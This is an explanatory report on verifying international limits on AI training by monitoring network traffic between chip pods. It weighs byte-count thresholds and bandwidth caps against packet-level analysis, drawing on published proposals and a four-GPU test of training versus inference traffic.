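# Are Byte Counts Enough to Verify Limits on AI Training, or Is Packet-Level Traffic Analysis Needed?

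## What a network monitor can measure and what a verifier needs to know

Verifying limits on AI training means checking, from outside a company or country, that its data centers are not training AI models beyond an agreed size. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Both run on the same chips, so an inspector who finds the chips learns how much computation the owner could do but very little about what the owner is doing. Several research groups have proposed monitoring the network cables between the chips, because ordinary large-scale training moves far more data between groups of chips than inference does. Some would only count or cap the bytes. Others argue that a violator can train with few bytes, and that a verifier needs the timing and size of individual packets or a record of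 their content.

### The two parties and the rule

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes its names for the two parties, "prover" and "verifier", from computer security. The prover runs the data center and must show that it complies, and the verifier checks whether it does. A prover may be a company, or a government answering for the companies on its territory. A verifier may be a national body, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons, or a third party like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The prover first declares its large clusters and what it uses them for, and the verifier then tests whether the declarations are accurate and complete.

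The rule to be verified bans or caps large training runs but does not restrict inference. Such rules usually set their threshold in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations in a run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites US Executive Order 14110, which from October 2023 until January 2025 required developers to report any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty could prohibit runs above a similar threshold. A network meter counts bytes, so the verifier has to infer operations from bytes, and there is no fixed ratio between the two. Most of the dispute over byte counts is about that inference.

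Network monitoring of any kind at a declared site gives no information about a site that the prover has kept secret. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden clusters as a separate task with its own methods, such as tracking chips from the factory onward, and they point out that a rational violator will go wherever detection is least likely.

### What crosses the network in training and in inference

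A language model handles text as tokens, word fragments each with an index number. In one training step, the chips run a batch of tokens forward through the model's layers. Each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The chips compare the model's predictions with the real text, then work backward through the layers to compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. The chips then adjust the parameters slightly and start the next step.

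A small group of chips would take far too long to do this for a large model. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates that thirteen of Nvidia's H100 chips have enough memory to hold the parameters of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, but that a developer who wants to finish training in 60 days needs about 18,500. (Meta reported using more than 16,000.) The developer therefore runs many copies of the model side by side, each on its own share of the text. Ordinarily, the copies average their gradients after every step, which is called gradient synchronization, so that they all make the same change. If they never synchronized, they would drift apart, and the developer would end up with many models that had each learned from a small fraction of the data. How rarely the copies can synchronize before quality suffers is an empirical question, and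 the answer matters a great deal to anyone counting bytes.

During inference, the model's parameters stay fixed. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) notes that inference involves only a forward pass and no gradients. Copies of the model serving different users therefore have nothing to synchronize, and each copy needs only input tokens from outside and sends only output tokens.

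The contrast between training and inference holds only for traffic between copies of a model. Chips that share a single copy exchange data constantly in both. A developer can split a copy by layers (pipeline parallelism), divide the arithmetic inside each layer (tensor parallelism) or, if the model contains many specialist subnetworks called experts, put different experts on different chips (expert parallelism). Each arrangement makes the chips pass activations or partial results to one another. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that expert traffic in inference is a few megabytes per operation. A meter can therefore use the contrast only at a boundary that encloses at least one whole copy.

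According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a full set of gradients or parameters takes P × s bytes, where P is the number of parameters and s is the number of bytes per value. The activations passing between two layers take B × T × d × s bytes, where B is the number of text sequences in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each, and d is the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. Activation traffic therefore grows with the amount of text as well as with the model, while gradient traffic grows only with the model. Tokens take up far less space than gradients or activations. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a token's index number in a vocabulary of 128,000 fits into 17 bits. With d at 10,000 and two bytes per value, the activations for the same token take 20 kilobytes.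 This is why the traffic of a model in service can be orders of magnitude smaller than the traffic of a training run.

Some legitimate traffic is also large. Before a group of chips can serve a model, it must load the parameters in one burst of P × s bytes. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) points out that this transfer runs in only one direction, unlike training traffic. Some operators also process prompts on one set of machines and generate the answers on another, so they must send the KV cache, the model's working memory of the prompt, from the first set to the second.

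### Where the meter sits

Chips sit in servers, servers in racks, and racks in larger units that vendors often call pods. In verification proposals, a pod is any group of AI chips with fast links among themselves and a metered or limited link to everything else. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* uses the standard terms for the directions of traffic. North-south traffic passes between the data center and the outside world, such as user requests, answers, and administrator logins. East-west traffic passes between machines inside the data center. It includes activations and gradients exchanged among chips, as well as datasets read from storage and models saved to it.

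Cankaya estimates about 0.8 gigabits per second of north-south traffic for a unit of 256 chips serving a model. The links that join such a unit to its neighbors could carry some 200,000 gigabits per second. A byte meter at the edge of the building, where there is far less traffic to record, would miss an ordinary training run completely, because gradient synchronization within one site is east-west traffic and never reaches that edge. Proposals that rely on byte counts therefore have to put their meters between pods.

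They also have to keep the pods small, because a meter at one level of the network misses traffic that stays below that level. Google's TPU pods can exceed 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without its traffic crossing a tap placed between pods. Scher and Thiergart use pods of 128 chips in their worked example. A reading of, say, a terabyte in a day would mean something quite different at the boundary of a 128-chip pod than at the boundary of a 9,000-chip pod.

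### Three levels of observation

The coarsest monitor keeps a running total of the bytes that cross a link. Dividing that total by the time and the link's capacity gives sustained utilization, the share of the link in use, averaged over minutes or hours. The log is small. One eight-byte reading every 15 seconds, the interval in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, comes to about 17 megabytes per counter per year. Encryption hides almost nothing at this level, since an encrypted message is about as long as the original. But averaging hides bursts. A link that runs at full speed for six seconds in every five minutes and is otherwise silent has the same two percent utilization as one that carries a steady trickle. This is why Sarbakysh and Moskvin's training runs appeared as flat lines on their graphs, when the true signal would have been a series of spikes near the link's full speed. Their monitor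 also counted packets, which yields an average packet size but no record of any single packet. A bandwidth cap belongs at this level too, but the equipment enforces a limit on the rate instead of reporting a breach.

Packet-level features are the size, timing, direction and order of individual packets, all of which stay readable when the payload is encrypted. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) attributes this leakage to the way efficient systems send data, not to flaws in the ciphers. Logging every packet takes much more storage than logging byte counts. A full 100-gigabit link carries about eight million 1,500-byte packets every second, so at 16 bytes per entry the log grows by about 11 terabytes a day.

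*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tests whether an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic between users and language models can identify the model, the category of prompt and the task that several AI agents are working on together. Its plots of ten models answering the same prompt show that reply packets arrive in a distinct rhythm for each model. This is good evidence that timing carries information about the workload. It is weaker evidence that timing analysis could verify a treaty, because the traffic studied is north-south (into and out of the data center) and a prover who controls the machines can pad and delay packets.

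The third level is content. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, can store either the data itself or only hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes. Storing all the data is impractical for most east-west links. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so a verifier would have to sample. If the tap stores hashes, the verifier holds only the hashes and timestamps, and the prover keeps the data for later checking, which may include re-running the computation. If the data is encrypted, nobody can interpret the recording without the keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the tap just behind the point where the site decrypts outside traffic. If the site encrypts its internal links too, the prover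 would have to store the session keys with the data. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the hard case is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose keys even the machine's owner cannot read.

### Two claims that need different evidence

Arguments over whether byte counts are enough tend to run together two things that a verifier might want to establish.

One is exclusion, which means showing that the traffic was too small for a forbidden run. Suppose that every feasible way of carrying out such a run moves at least M bytes across pod boundaries. If a complete meter recorded fewer than M, no such run took place, and the verifier need not know what the chips did instead. The argument has two premises, that the meter missed nothing and that M is a true minimum. The second is less secure because it has to hold for every training method, including unpublished ones, and an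 invention that halves the communication required would also halve M.

The other is identification, in which the traffic shows which activity took place. This requires that different activities leave different traces, and that those traces be difficult or expensive to imitate. Rahman and Tajdari pose an identification question when they ask whether a monitored chip is training a model, although they answer it mainly from readings such as power draw and temperature. Byte counts are poorly suited to identification. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who favor byte counts, concede that the counts cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another.

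If the exclusion argument fails, that does not prove a violation, since a high byte count may come from loading a model. If it succeeds, the prover still may not have been serving customers, because a pod could spend the year training small models internally and send almost nothing. Whether that matters depends on the treaty. If the treaty only bans large runs, the verifier needs only exclusion. Enforcing a rule about which models a company may serve, or what data it may train on, requires identifying the workload and probably examining the traffic's content.

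The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that coarse totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, will not be enough to guard against covert development or deployment. It considers an agreement with several rules about development and deployment. Some of the disagreement over byte counts is about what the treaty should say.

### Three tests of sufficiency

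The same draft offers a usable standard, which is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Three quantities make this standard concrete.

The rate of missed violations is the share of forbidden runs that the verifier fails to flag, and the rate of false alarms is the share of permitted activity that it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other. Rahman and Tajdari observe that a regulator hunting for covert training would accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a company renting out chips would prefer the reverse.

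Both figures are harder to interpret when the verifier checks repeatedly, as it can during a large run that lasts for months. If each check had an independent one percent chance of catching the run, a thousand checks would almost certainly catch it. But the checks are not independent, because a disguise that works once will probably work again. For honest provers, a one percent false alarm rate would still produce about ten accusations in a thousand checks of lawful activity. According to the draft, an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation.

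Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that develops such systems, defines the "inefficiency multiple" as the chip-hours a training run needs under a restriction divided by the chip-hours it needs without one. If the multiple is high enough to make a forbidden run hopelessly slow, the restriction can work without detecting anything. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming for a multiple of about 100.

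How much protection a hundredfold slowdown provides depends on the size of the site. At 40 percent of peak speed, the utilization that Lucid Computing assumes for training, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Slowed a hundredfold, they would need eight years to complete a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A million such chips would need about ten months, if the slowdown were the same at that scale. The relevant slowdown is that of the method a violator could use with the least loss of speed, which may not be the method developers use today.

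## Bandwidth-limited pods: the argument that few bytes rule out large training

The idea of limiting large training runs by restricting the links between chips comes from export control. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, tightened its rules on AI chips and asked the public for designs that could earn an exemption. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) outlines one such design, a product containing up to 256 AI chips with fast links among themselves. In at least one direction, data could cross the product's outer boundary at no more than 1 GB per second. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret key so that chips in the set could recognize one another. A buyer could train small and medium models on such a product but would struggle to combine many of these products to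 train a large model.

Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, took up the request three months later in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Its subtitle, as given on the RAND catalogue page reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, repeats the bureau's question almost word for word. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp and colleagues with introducing the mechanism as a "Fixed Set", a small group of tightly networked chips that are hard to network with others. A month later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described much the same mechanism as a way to enforce "compute caps". It left the right bandwidth limit to further research and called this kind of hardware enforcement highly speculative.

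Selling chips in fixed sets does not restrict chips that are already in data centers. Scher and Thiergart proposed restricting the network equipment around the chips instead, in work written in 2024 and released as a paper in June 2025. An operator would group existing chips into pods and throttle the links between them, and inspectors would check the equipment in person and by camera. The verifier would not need to see the prover's code, data or model. Scher and Thiergart judge this feasible in under two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds that limits at the data center are quicker to introduce but depend on continuing oversight of the site, while limits in the chip would probably take years to develop and be harder to undo. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* still lists selling chips in fixed sets.

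The change of location also changed the purpose. BIS wanted a product that was safe to export, whereas Scher and Thiergart want a data center's wiring to be evidence that its owner is not doing large training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an agreement could limit data center networking directly, so that a site above the limit would be in violation whatever its chips were computing.

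### The limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest

Scher and Thiergart take their example pod size from Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta trained mostly with each copy of the model spread over 128 H100 chips. They want pods large enough to serve a model efficiently but not much larger, because each extra chip would let a violator do more inside one pod.

At two bytes per value, a set of gradients for this model takes 810 GB. Each pod has to send one set and receive one set per training step, and a step took about 6.2 seconds, so ordinary training needs about 131 GB per second in each direction. The serving estimate starts from Meta's report that 16 chips can read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. Scaled up to 128 chips, at 17 bits per token, that comes to 85 KB per second. Generating answers is slower and needs less bandwidth. Training traffic is therefore about 1.5 million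 times as large as serving traffic.

A violator would use training methods that need less communication, so Scher and Thiergart allow for them. They suppose that each pod could work alone for 100 steps between exchanges and compress what it sends a hundredfold. The required bandwidth then falls by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB per second. They admit that multiplying the two reductions is imprecise, since the evidence for them comes from separate experiments, and they describe the adjustment as a large source of error. To slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold, they suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB per second) in each direction. An ordinary link between chips in a data center can exceed 400 gigabits per second.

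At the limit of 125 KB per second, a link carries 0.97 TB in 90 days, slightly more than one uncompressed set of Llama's gradients. Loading the model into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally restores full bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the model loads in 16 seconds.

A violator could also use that switch to exchange gradients. With one exchange every 48 hours, the pods would work separately for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 100 steps in the calculation, but the cap would no longer be what limited the run. Loading a model requires only inbound traffic, while combining the work of several pods requires each pod to send data as well. Scher and Thiergart suggest separate limits for the two directions. If the switch lifted only the inbound limit, a pod could load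 a model at full speed but would still have to send its gradients at 125 KB per second.

The hundredfold slowdown also depends on an assumption about how long pods can usefully train alone. Under the cap, a compressed exchange of 8.1 GB takes 18 hours, while the computation between exchanges takes about ten minutes. If the pods wait for each exchange to finish, the run is roughly a hundred times slower. If they could keep training for the whole 18 hours, about 10,000 steps, without harming the model, they would lose almost no time. Low-communication training methods aim to make this possible, so the slowdown depends as much on their progress as on the network equipment.

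Pods could also exchange activations, if a violator placed successive layers of one very large model on different pods. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods arranged this way, with a model designed to keep the activations small, at 5,000 two-byte values per token. At 125 KB per second, 12.5 tokens pass from one pod to the next each second. A hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250, but Llama trained about 2,000 times faster, at 2.6 million tokens per second. The safety margin is still smaller than it looks, because activations are thousands or tens of thousands of times larger than tokens, while gradients are more than a million times larger, and activations grow more slowly than the model does.

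### The same arithmetic for a larger model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the comparison for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take 671 billion × 2 bytes, or 1.34 TB. If the pods exchange them every 10 seconds, each pod needs about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second in each direction. For serving, they assume 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, for a total of 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

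The table sets the two examples side by side and applies Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold saving to both.

| | Llama 3.1, pod of 128 chips | DeepSeek-R1, pod of 72 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One set of gradients | 810 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Time between exchanges in ordinary training | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Ordinary training, each way | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Training with 10,000 times less traffic, each way | 13.1 MB/s | 13.4 MB/s |
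| Serving text | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Ordinary training ÷ serving | 1,500,000 | 93,000 |
| Low-traffic training ÷ serving | 150 | 9 |

Training needs almost the same bandwidth in both columns, so the ratio shrinks mainly because the assumed serving speed is higher. Scher and Thiergart assumed about 310 tokens per second per chip, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000, which they regard as the upper end for existing hardware. The resulting gap of 93,000 is still enormous, but a 10,000-fold saving would reduce it to about nine. That is a small margin, particularly since the saving is a rough guess that could be wrong in either direction.

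On these numbers, the 72-chip pod would also break Scher and Thiergart's limit by serving honest customers, since 1.4 MB per second is more than eleven times 125 KB per second. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens can be compressed to less than one bit each. At one bit each, the pod would need only 90 KB per second, which is within the limit. Keeping the limit this tight therefore requires building compression into the serving software.

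The packaging around each token matters even more. Cankaya estimates that a commercial service adds about 250 bytes of labels and formatting to each token it streams to a customer, and that a 256-chip unit therefore sends about 96 MB per second. A 128-chip pod would send half that, 48 MB per second, which is more than three times what low-traffic training would need. The byte argument holds only if the pod sends bare tokens and the operator adds the packaging outside it.

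### Why a low count is informative and a high count is ambiguous

A prover can always add bytes, since a pod with no data to send can transmit random numbers. Removing bytes from a training run is much harder because the pods have to exchange model updates. The prover can reduce that traffic only by changing the training algorithm or compressing the updates, and either may slow training or make the model worse.

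This asymmetry makes byte counts useful evidence. A pod that never exceeds 125 KB per second moves at most 10.8 GB in a day. Unless someone has found a training method that needs far less communication than those in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, such a pod is not contributing efficiently to a large training run with other pods.

A daily total of 1 TB is not enough to distinguish training from legitimate uses. Low-traffic training at 13.1 MB per second moves 1.1 TB a day in each direction, but the total could also come from a service that generates images, or from loading a model the size of Llama, which accounts for 0.8 TB. Separate counts for each direction would help, because loading a model is almost entirely inbound, but a prover who expected that check could send outbound padding during every legitimate model load.

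Measurements taken on the chip lack this asymmetry. Scher and Thiergart give an illustrative case in which training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 percent. A violator could slow the training to 20 percent to match the reading for inference, but would then need twice the time or twice the chips. A government determined to cheat might well accept that. Matching the network traffic of a text service would take far more time or chips, as long as training needs more communication than serving does.

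An alarm that only reports high byte counts leaves the verifier to decide which ones are suspicious. If operators routinely send large volumes for legitimate reasons, or pad their traffic so that large volumes look routine, the verifier must either investigate constantly or start ignoring the alarm. A bandwidth cap avoids this problem by making high counts impossible outside the permitted openings, but it also prevents some honest users from sending what they need to send.

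Even a low byte count doesn't rule out large training if data can leave the pod by another route. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. That is about five times the 13.1 MB per second in their calculation. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a conductive shell that blocks radio signals. Later designs also restrict which machines a pod may contact, and Lucid Computing would have inspectors open the servers to look for undeclared wireless parts.

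### What a pod can compute without its neighbors

A cap on traffic between pods limits how much the pods can be used together, but a violator can still run the chips inside each pod at full speed for as long as they last. The total computation is the number of chips, times the FLOP per second each sustains, times the number of seconds they run.

A pod of 72 chips that together sustain 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second can perform about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days without sending a byte across its boundary. That rate is about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, ten times what an H100 sustains at 40 percent of its peak, so it assumes a recent chip working at low numerical precision. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 45 such pods 90 days, or a single pod almost eleven years.

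Small pods can therefore help to verify a prohibition on training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. To break it, the 45 pods would have to combine their work, which the bandwidth cap is meant to prevent. If they didn't, they would produce 45 separate models, each trained with about two percent of the prohibited computation. Smaller pods of 128 H100s would give a wider safety margin, since a violator would need roughly 250 of them.

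The argument fails for thresholds low enough for a single pod to reach. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which nine of the newer pods could match in 90 days. It also notes that the US executive order of 2023 set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained on biological sequences, because of their potential use in designing weapons. One 72-chip pod would pass that threshold in four days, so even the strictest limit on its external traffic could not show that it had stayed below it.

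Pod size matters in the same way. To prevent anyone from completing 10²⁶ FLOP within a year inside a single pod, an agreement would have to keep pods below about 790 chips of this speed. Cankaya warns about Google's pods of more than 9,000 chips. Even if 9,000 chips were each only as fast as an H100, they would perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than GPT-4 required. At the speed assumed for the 72-chip pod, they would perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

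The industry is moving toward larger units. Lockwood notes that Nvidia's fast domain held 8 chips on one circuit board in the H100 generation and holds 72 in a rack with the GB200. Cankaya mentions an upcoming 576-chip version and expects more kinds of traffic to stay inside such units as they grow. A verifier who relies on byte counts would have to persuade operators to divide these machines or accept that each one can do more without being observed.

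Honest serving also favors larger pods. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek processed prompts for its R1 model on groups of 4 servers and generated the answers on groups of 18. With eight chips per server, a group of 18 has 144 chips, more than Scher and Thiergart's pod. An operator who wanted both groups inside one boundary, so that the model's working memory of each prompt never crossed it, would need at least 176 chips.

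### Changing methods and the cost to honest operators

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* doubts that limits of this kind will last. It cites Google DeepMind work that cut the bandwidth needed for training about a hundredfold while reaching comparable performance. How much this weakens a limit depends on how low the limit is. A hundredfold saving would cut Llama's requirement from 131 GB per second to 1.3 GB per second, so the 1 GB per second limit in BIS's example would barely slow the run. Scher and Thiergart's limit is 8,000 times lower than that and already allows for a 10,000-fold saving. Training would need a further hundredfold improvement to fit under it.

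Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that distributed training will completely close the gap between gradients and tokens, though they expect the limits would have to change as methods improve. They worry more that developers might come to spend most of their computation on having models write high-quality text, and only a small part on training new models with that text. The writing is inference, so it would run at full speed under the cap, which would slow only the training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, raises a similar difficulty.

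*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also objects that a developer could split a run into smaller tasks, each within the limit for its own cluster. This objection is weaker where the parts must exchange gradients often, because the cap obstructs that exchange, but it is strong where the parts need to be combined only at the end or where one pod can finish its part before another begins. The paper concludes that governments should use such limits only together with mechanisms that track total computation over time, and the arithmetic for isolated pods supports that conclusion.

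If an operator can install the equipment quickly, a government can also have it removed quickly. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage, because states may be more willing to join an agreement they can leave, and could relax the limits if large training became safe. But they acknowledge that a change of government could end the arrangement almost immediately, and they compare this to the US withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. For an agreement meant to last decades, they would want something more permanent.

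Among lawful services, a bandwidth limit would mainly hinder those that handle images, audio and video. A generated picture is far larger than a paragraph of text, so a limit derived from tokens may be too low to deliver one. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this. Most pods could handle only text, with closer oversight of the few that handle other media. Alternatively, the operator could compress the files on one side of the boundary and restore them on the other, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be difficult. If only outgoing data were strictly limited, models could receive pictures and video but answer only in text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin later found that image and video generation stayed below 1 MB per second in a test on four GPUs, but 1 MB per second is eight times the limit in Scher and Thiergart's example.

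## A four-GPU test of byte thresholds

Scher and Thiergart calculated their limits but did not test them on hardware. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea with four GPUs and a single network link. Scher supervised the project, so the test was not fully independent of the proposal, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their cluster configuration and instructions so that others can repeat it. They examined whether training and inference traffic differ on a real link as much as the calculations predict, and whether a violator could get under a byte threshold by making the machines communicate less often.

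### Two servers and one link

The cluster consisted of two servers from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. Each server stood in for a pod, and the pod's boundary was the 100-gigabit Ethernet link between the servers, which can carry 12.5 GB per second in each direction. The two chips inside a server exchanged data at about 32 GB per second, because this cheaper version of the A100 lacked Nvidia's fast direct connections, which run at about 600 GB per second in a typical training cluster. Data therefore moved only about two and a half times as fast inside each pod as across its boundary.

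Two training workloads represented violations. They continued the training of Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, each for 400 steps on a public collection of web text. Both used all four chips with full sharding, in which each chip stores only a slice of the model and fetches the other slices from the other chips as needed. The link therefore carried parameters as well as gradients, which made the training traffic somewhat heavier than gradient synchronization alone.

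As examples of lawful use, Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answering text prompts, an image generator making 1,024-by-1,024-pixel pictures, and a video generator making five-second clips. The text model fit on one server, so it didn't send activations between layers over the link.

A small program on each server read the network counters and sent their values every 15 seconds to Prometheus, an open-source database for such measurements. The graphs mostly show five-minute averages, each covering about 20 readings.

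### What crossed the link

Training traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB per second for both models, although one graph shows a training run nearer 1 GB per second. Text inference averaged about 10 kB per second. Image generation produced the most traffic of the lawful uses, peaking at about 700 kB per second. Video generation produced less because the chips spend so long computing each clip.

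Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two alerts. One fires when traffic stays above 1 MB per second, and the other when more than 2 GB crosses the link within an hour. The table compares the workloads with both thresholds. The last column is simple multiplication, and the figure for low-communication training is an estimate explained below.

| Workload | Rate between servers | Multiple of 1 MB/s | Total if the rate lasted an hour |
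|---|---|---|---|
| Text inference | about 10 kB/s | 0.01 | 0.04 GB |
| Image generation, at its peak | about 700 kB/s | 0.7 | 2.5 GB |
| Low-communication training, estimated average | about 20 MB/s | 20 | 72 GB |
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s | 2,000–3,000 | 7,200–10,800 GB |

For steady traffic, the hourly alert is stricter than the per-second one, since 2 GB in an hour is about 560 kB per second. Image generation stayed under the 1 MB per second threshold, but a service that ran at its peak rate for an hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the hourly alert. The test load was also light, with one request every two seconds. Each picture therefore accounts for about 1.4 MB, and a server that delivered one picture per second would exceed both thresholds.

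The text service was just as lightly loaded, with one answer of about 500 words every two seconds. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's DeepSeek-R1 calculation, the 72-chip pod would send 1.4 MB per second, enough to trigger the alert. They say their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster. A verifier would have to raise the thresholds for a bigger pod, which would use up some of the wide margin in the table.

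They also chose the thresholds after seeing the traffic, partly from what they call "rough visual cues" in the graphs, so it is unsurprising that the thresholds separate ordinary training from inference on the same machines. The experiment gives no rate of false alarms or missed violations, and a handful of runs is too few to estimate one. It does show that the gap between ordinary training and inference is so large that the exact threshold hardly matters for ordinary training.

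### Exchanging updates every 500 steps

In the more demanding trial, Sarbakysh and Moskvin imitated a violator who tries to send less data. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama with DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for many steps and then average their changes. The groups averaged their changes every 500 steps; *DiLoCo* (2023), which introduced the method, gives several hundred as typical. All other training traffic stayed inside the servers.

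Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB in the ordinary run to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady 2 GB per second, the graph showed no traffic except for occasional bursts that reached 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second. The alert still fired, since even the smaller bursts were 150 times the threshold.

The average alone would probably have caught the low-communication run, though this is an estimate because Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not give the length of either run. At 2 GB per second, the other run would have taken 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, to transfer its 10 TB. If the low-communication run lasted about as long, its 100 GB would average 20 MB per second, which is 20 times the threshold. Using the lower figure of 1 GB per second doubles the time and halves the average to ten times the threshold. The average would have dropped to the threshold of 1 MB per second only if the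 low-communication run had lasted about 28 hours.

The assumption of equal length could be wrong. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor equal to the number of steps between exchanges. That factor would be 500 here, but the reported drop is about a hundredfold, so the two runs probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in their number of steps or in the precision of the values they sent. The low-communication run may also have been short. If its graph shows five-minute averages, a burst of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second is 45 to 60 GB, and two such bursts would account for the whole 100 GB. If each burst was one exchange, the run lasted about 1,000 steps.

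The hourly alert avoids this uncertainty. At two bytes per value, an update for 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB, eight times the hourly allowance, so a single exchange at full size and speed sets off the alert no matter how long the servers had sent no traffic beforehand.

A violator could stay under the allowance by compressing the update and sending it slowly. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, cut exchanged values to four bits each and found no sign of worse performance, even in models with a billion parameters. Four-bit values would shrink the 16 GB update to 4 GB, which would stay under the hourly alert if the transfer took a little over two hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this. Whether it would work depends on how well the model learns when its copies synchronize only about every two hours.

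### What a cap of 1 MB per second would do

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that 1 MB per second could also serve as a hard limit, which would stop a violating run from finishing in a reasonable time. This is clearly right for ordinary training. Moving 10 TB at that speed takes 116 days, so an 83-minute run would take about 2,000 times as long.

The low-communication run would slow down much less. Its 100 GB would take about 28 hours to transfer, roughly 20 times the estimated length of the original run, or about ten times if the 100 GB counts traffic in both directions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* aims for a slowdown of about a hundredfold. At that proposal's stricter limit of 125 kB per second, the same transfer would take about nine days, and the slowdown would be 80- to 160-fold if the servers waited for each exchange to finish. But image generation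 at 700 kB per second would exceed that limit. Even with four chips, then, one threshold cannot both slow a basic low-communication method a hundredfold and allow the image generation in the test.

### Sampled rates and running totals

Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out a gap in their prototype. Its 1 MB per second alert responded only to the rate at the end of each 15-second period, so a violator who knew the schedule could transmit between checks and pause for each one. In 14 seconds at full speed, the link could carry 175 GB, more than the entire low-communication run sent.

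The hourly alert covers this gap because it uses a running total rather than a rate checked at intervals. Prometheus' *Metric types* defines a counter as a cumulative value that can only increase, or return to zero on a restart. If the counter on a link stands at 500 GB at noon and 516 GB fifteen seconds later, 16 GB crossed in between, whether in one burst or a steady stream. If the monitor then missed every reading for ten minutes, the following reading would still give the full total, and only the timing of the traffic would be lost.

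Network engineers rely on the same property at much finer timescales. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts*, read byte counters on switches in a Facebook data center every 25 microseconds. Their software missed about 1 percent of readings at that interval, about 10 percent at 10 microseconds, and all of them at 1 microsecond. The totals stayed accurate despite missed readings, because each successful reading included every byte since the previous successful one.

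A monitor that reads the byte counter every 15 seconds can therefore still detect traffic between readings. The difference between consecutive readings, divided by 15, is the true average rate per second for the whole interval, so a 16 GB burst anywhere inside it would show up as an average of more than 1 GB per second.

The length of the averaging window also matters. An alert that requires a high rate for five minutes would miss a DiLoCo exchange if it tested each 15-second rate separately, because the exchange ends within seconds and the rate then falls close to zero. Averaged over five minutes, the same 16 GB comes to 53 MB per second, and the average stays high until the burst drops out of the window. The Prometheus manual page *Functions* recommends averaging over a window for alerts for a similar reason, which is that brief changes in a rate can reset the alert's timer.

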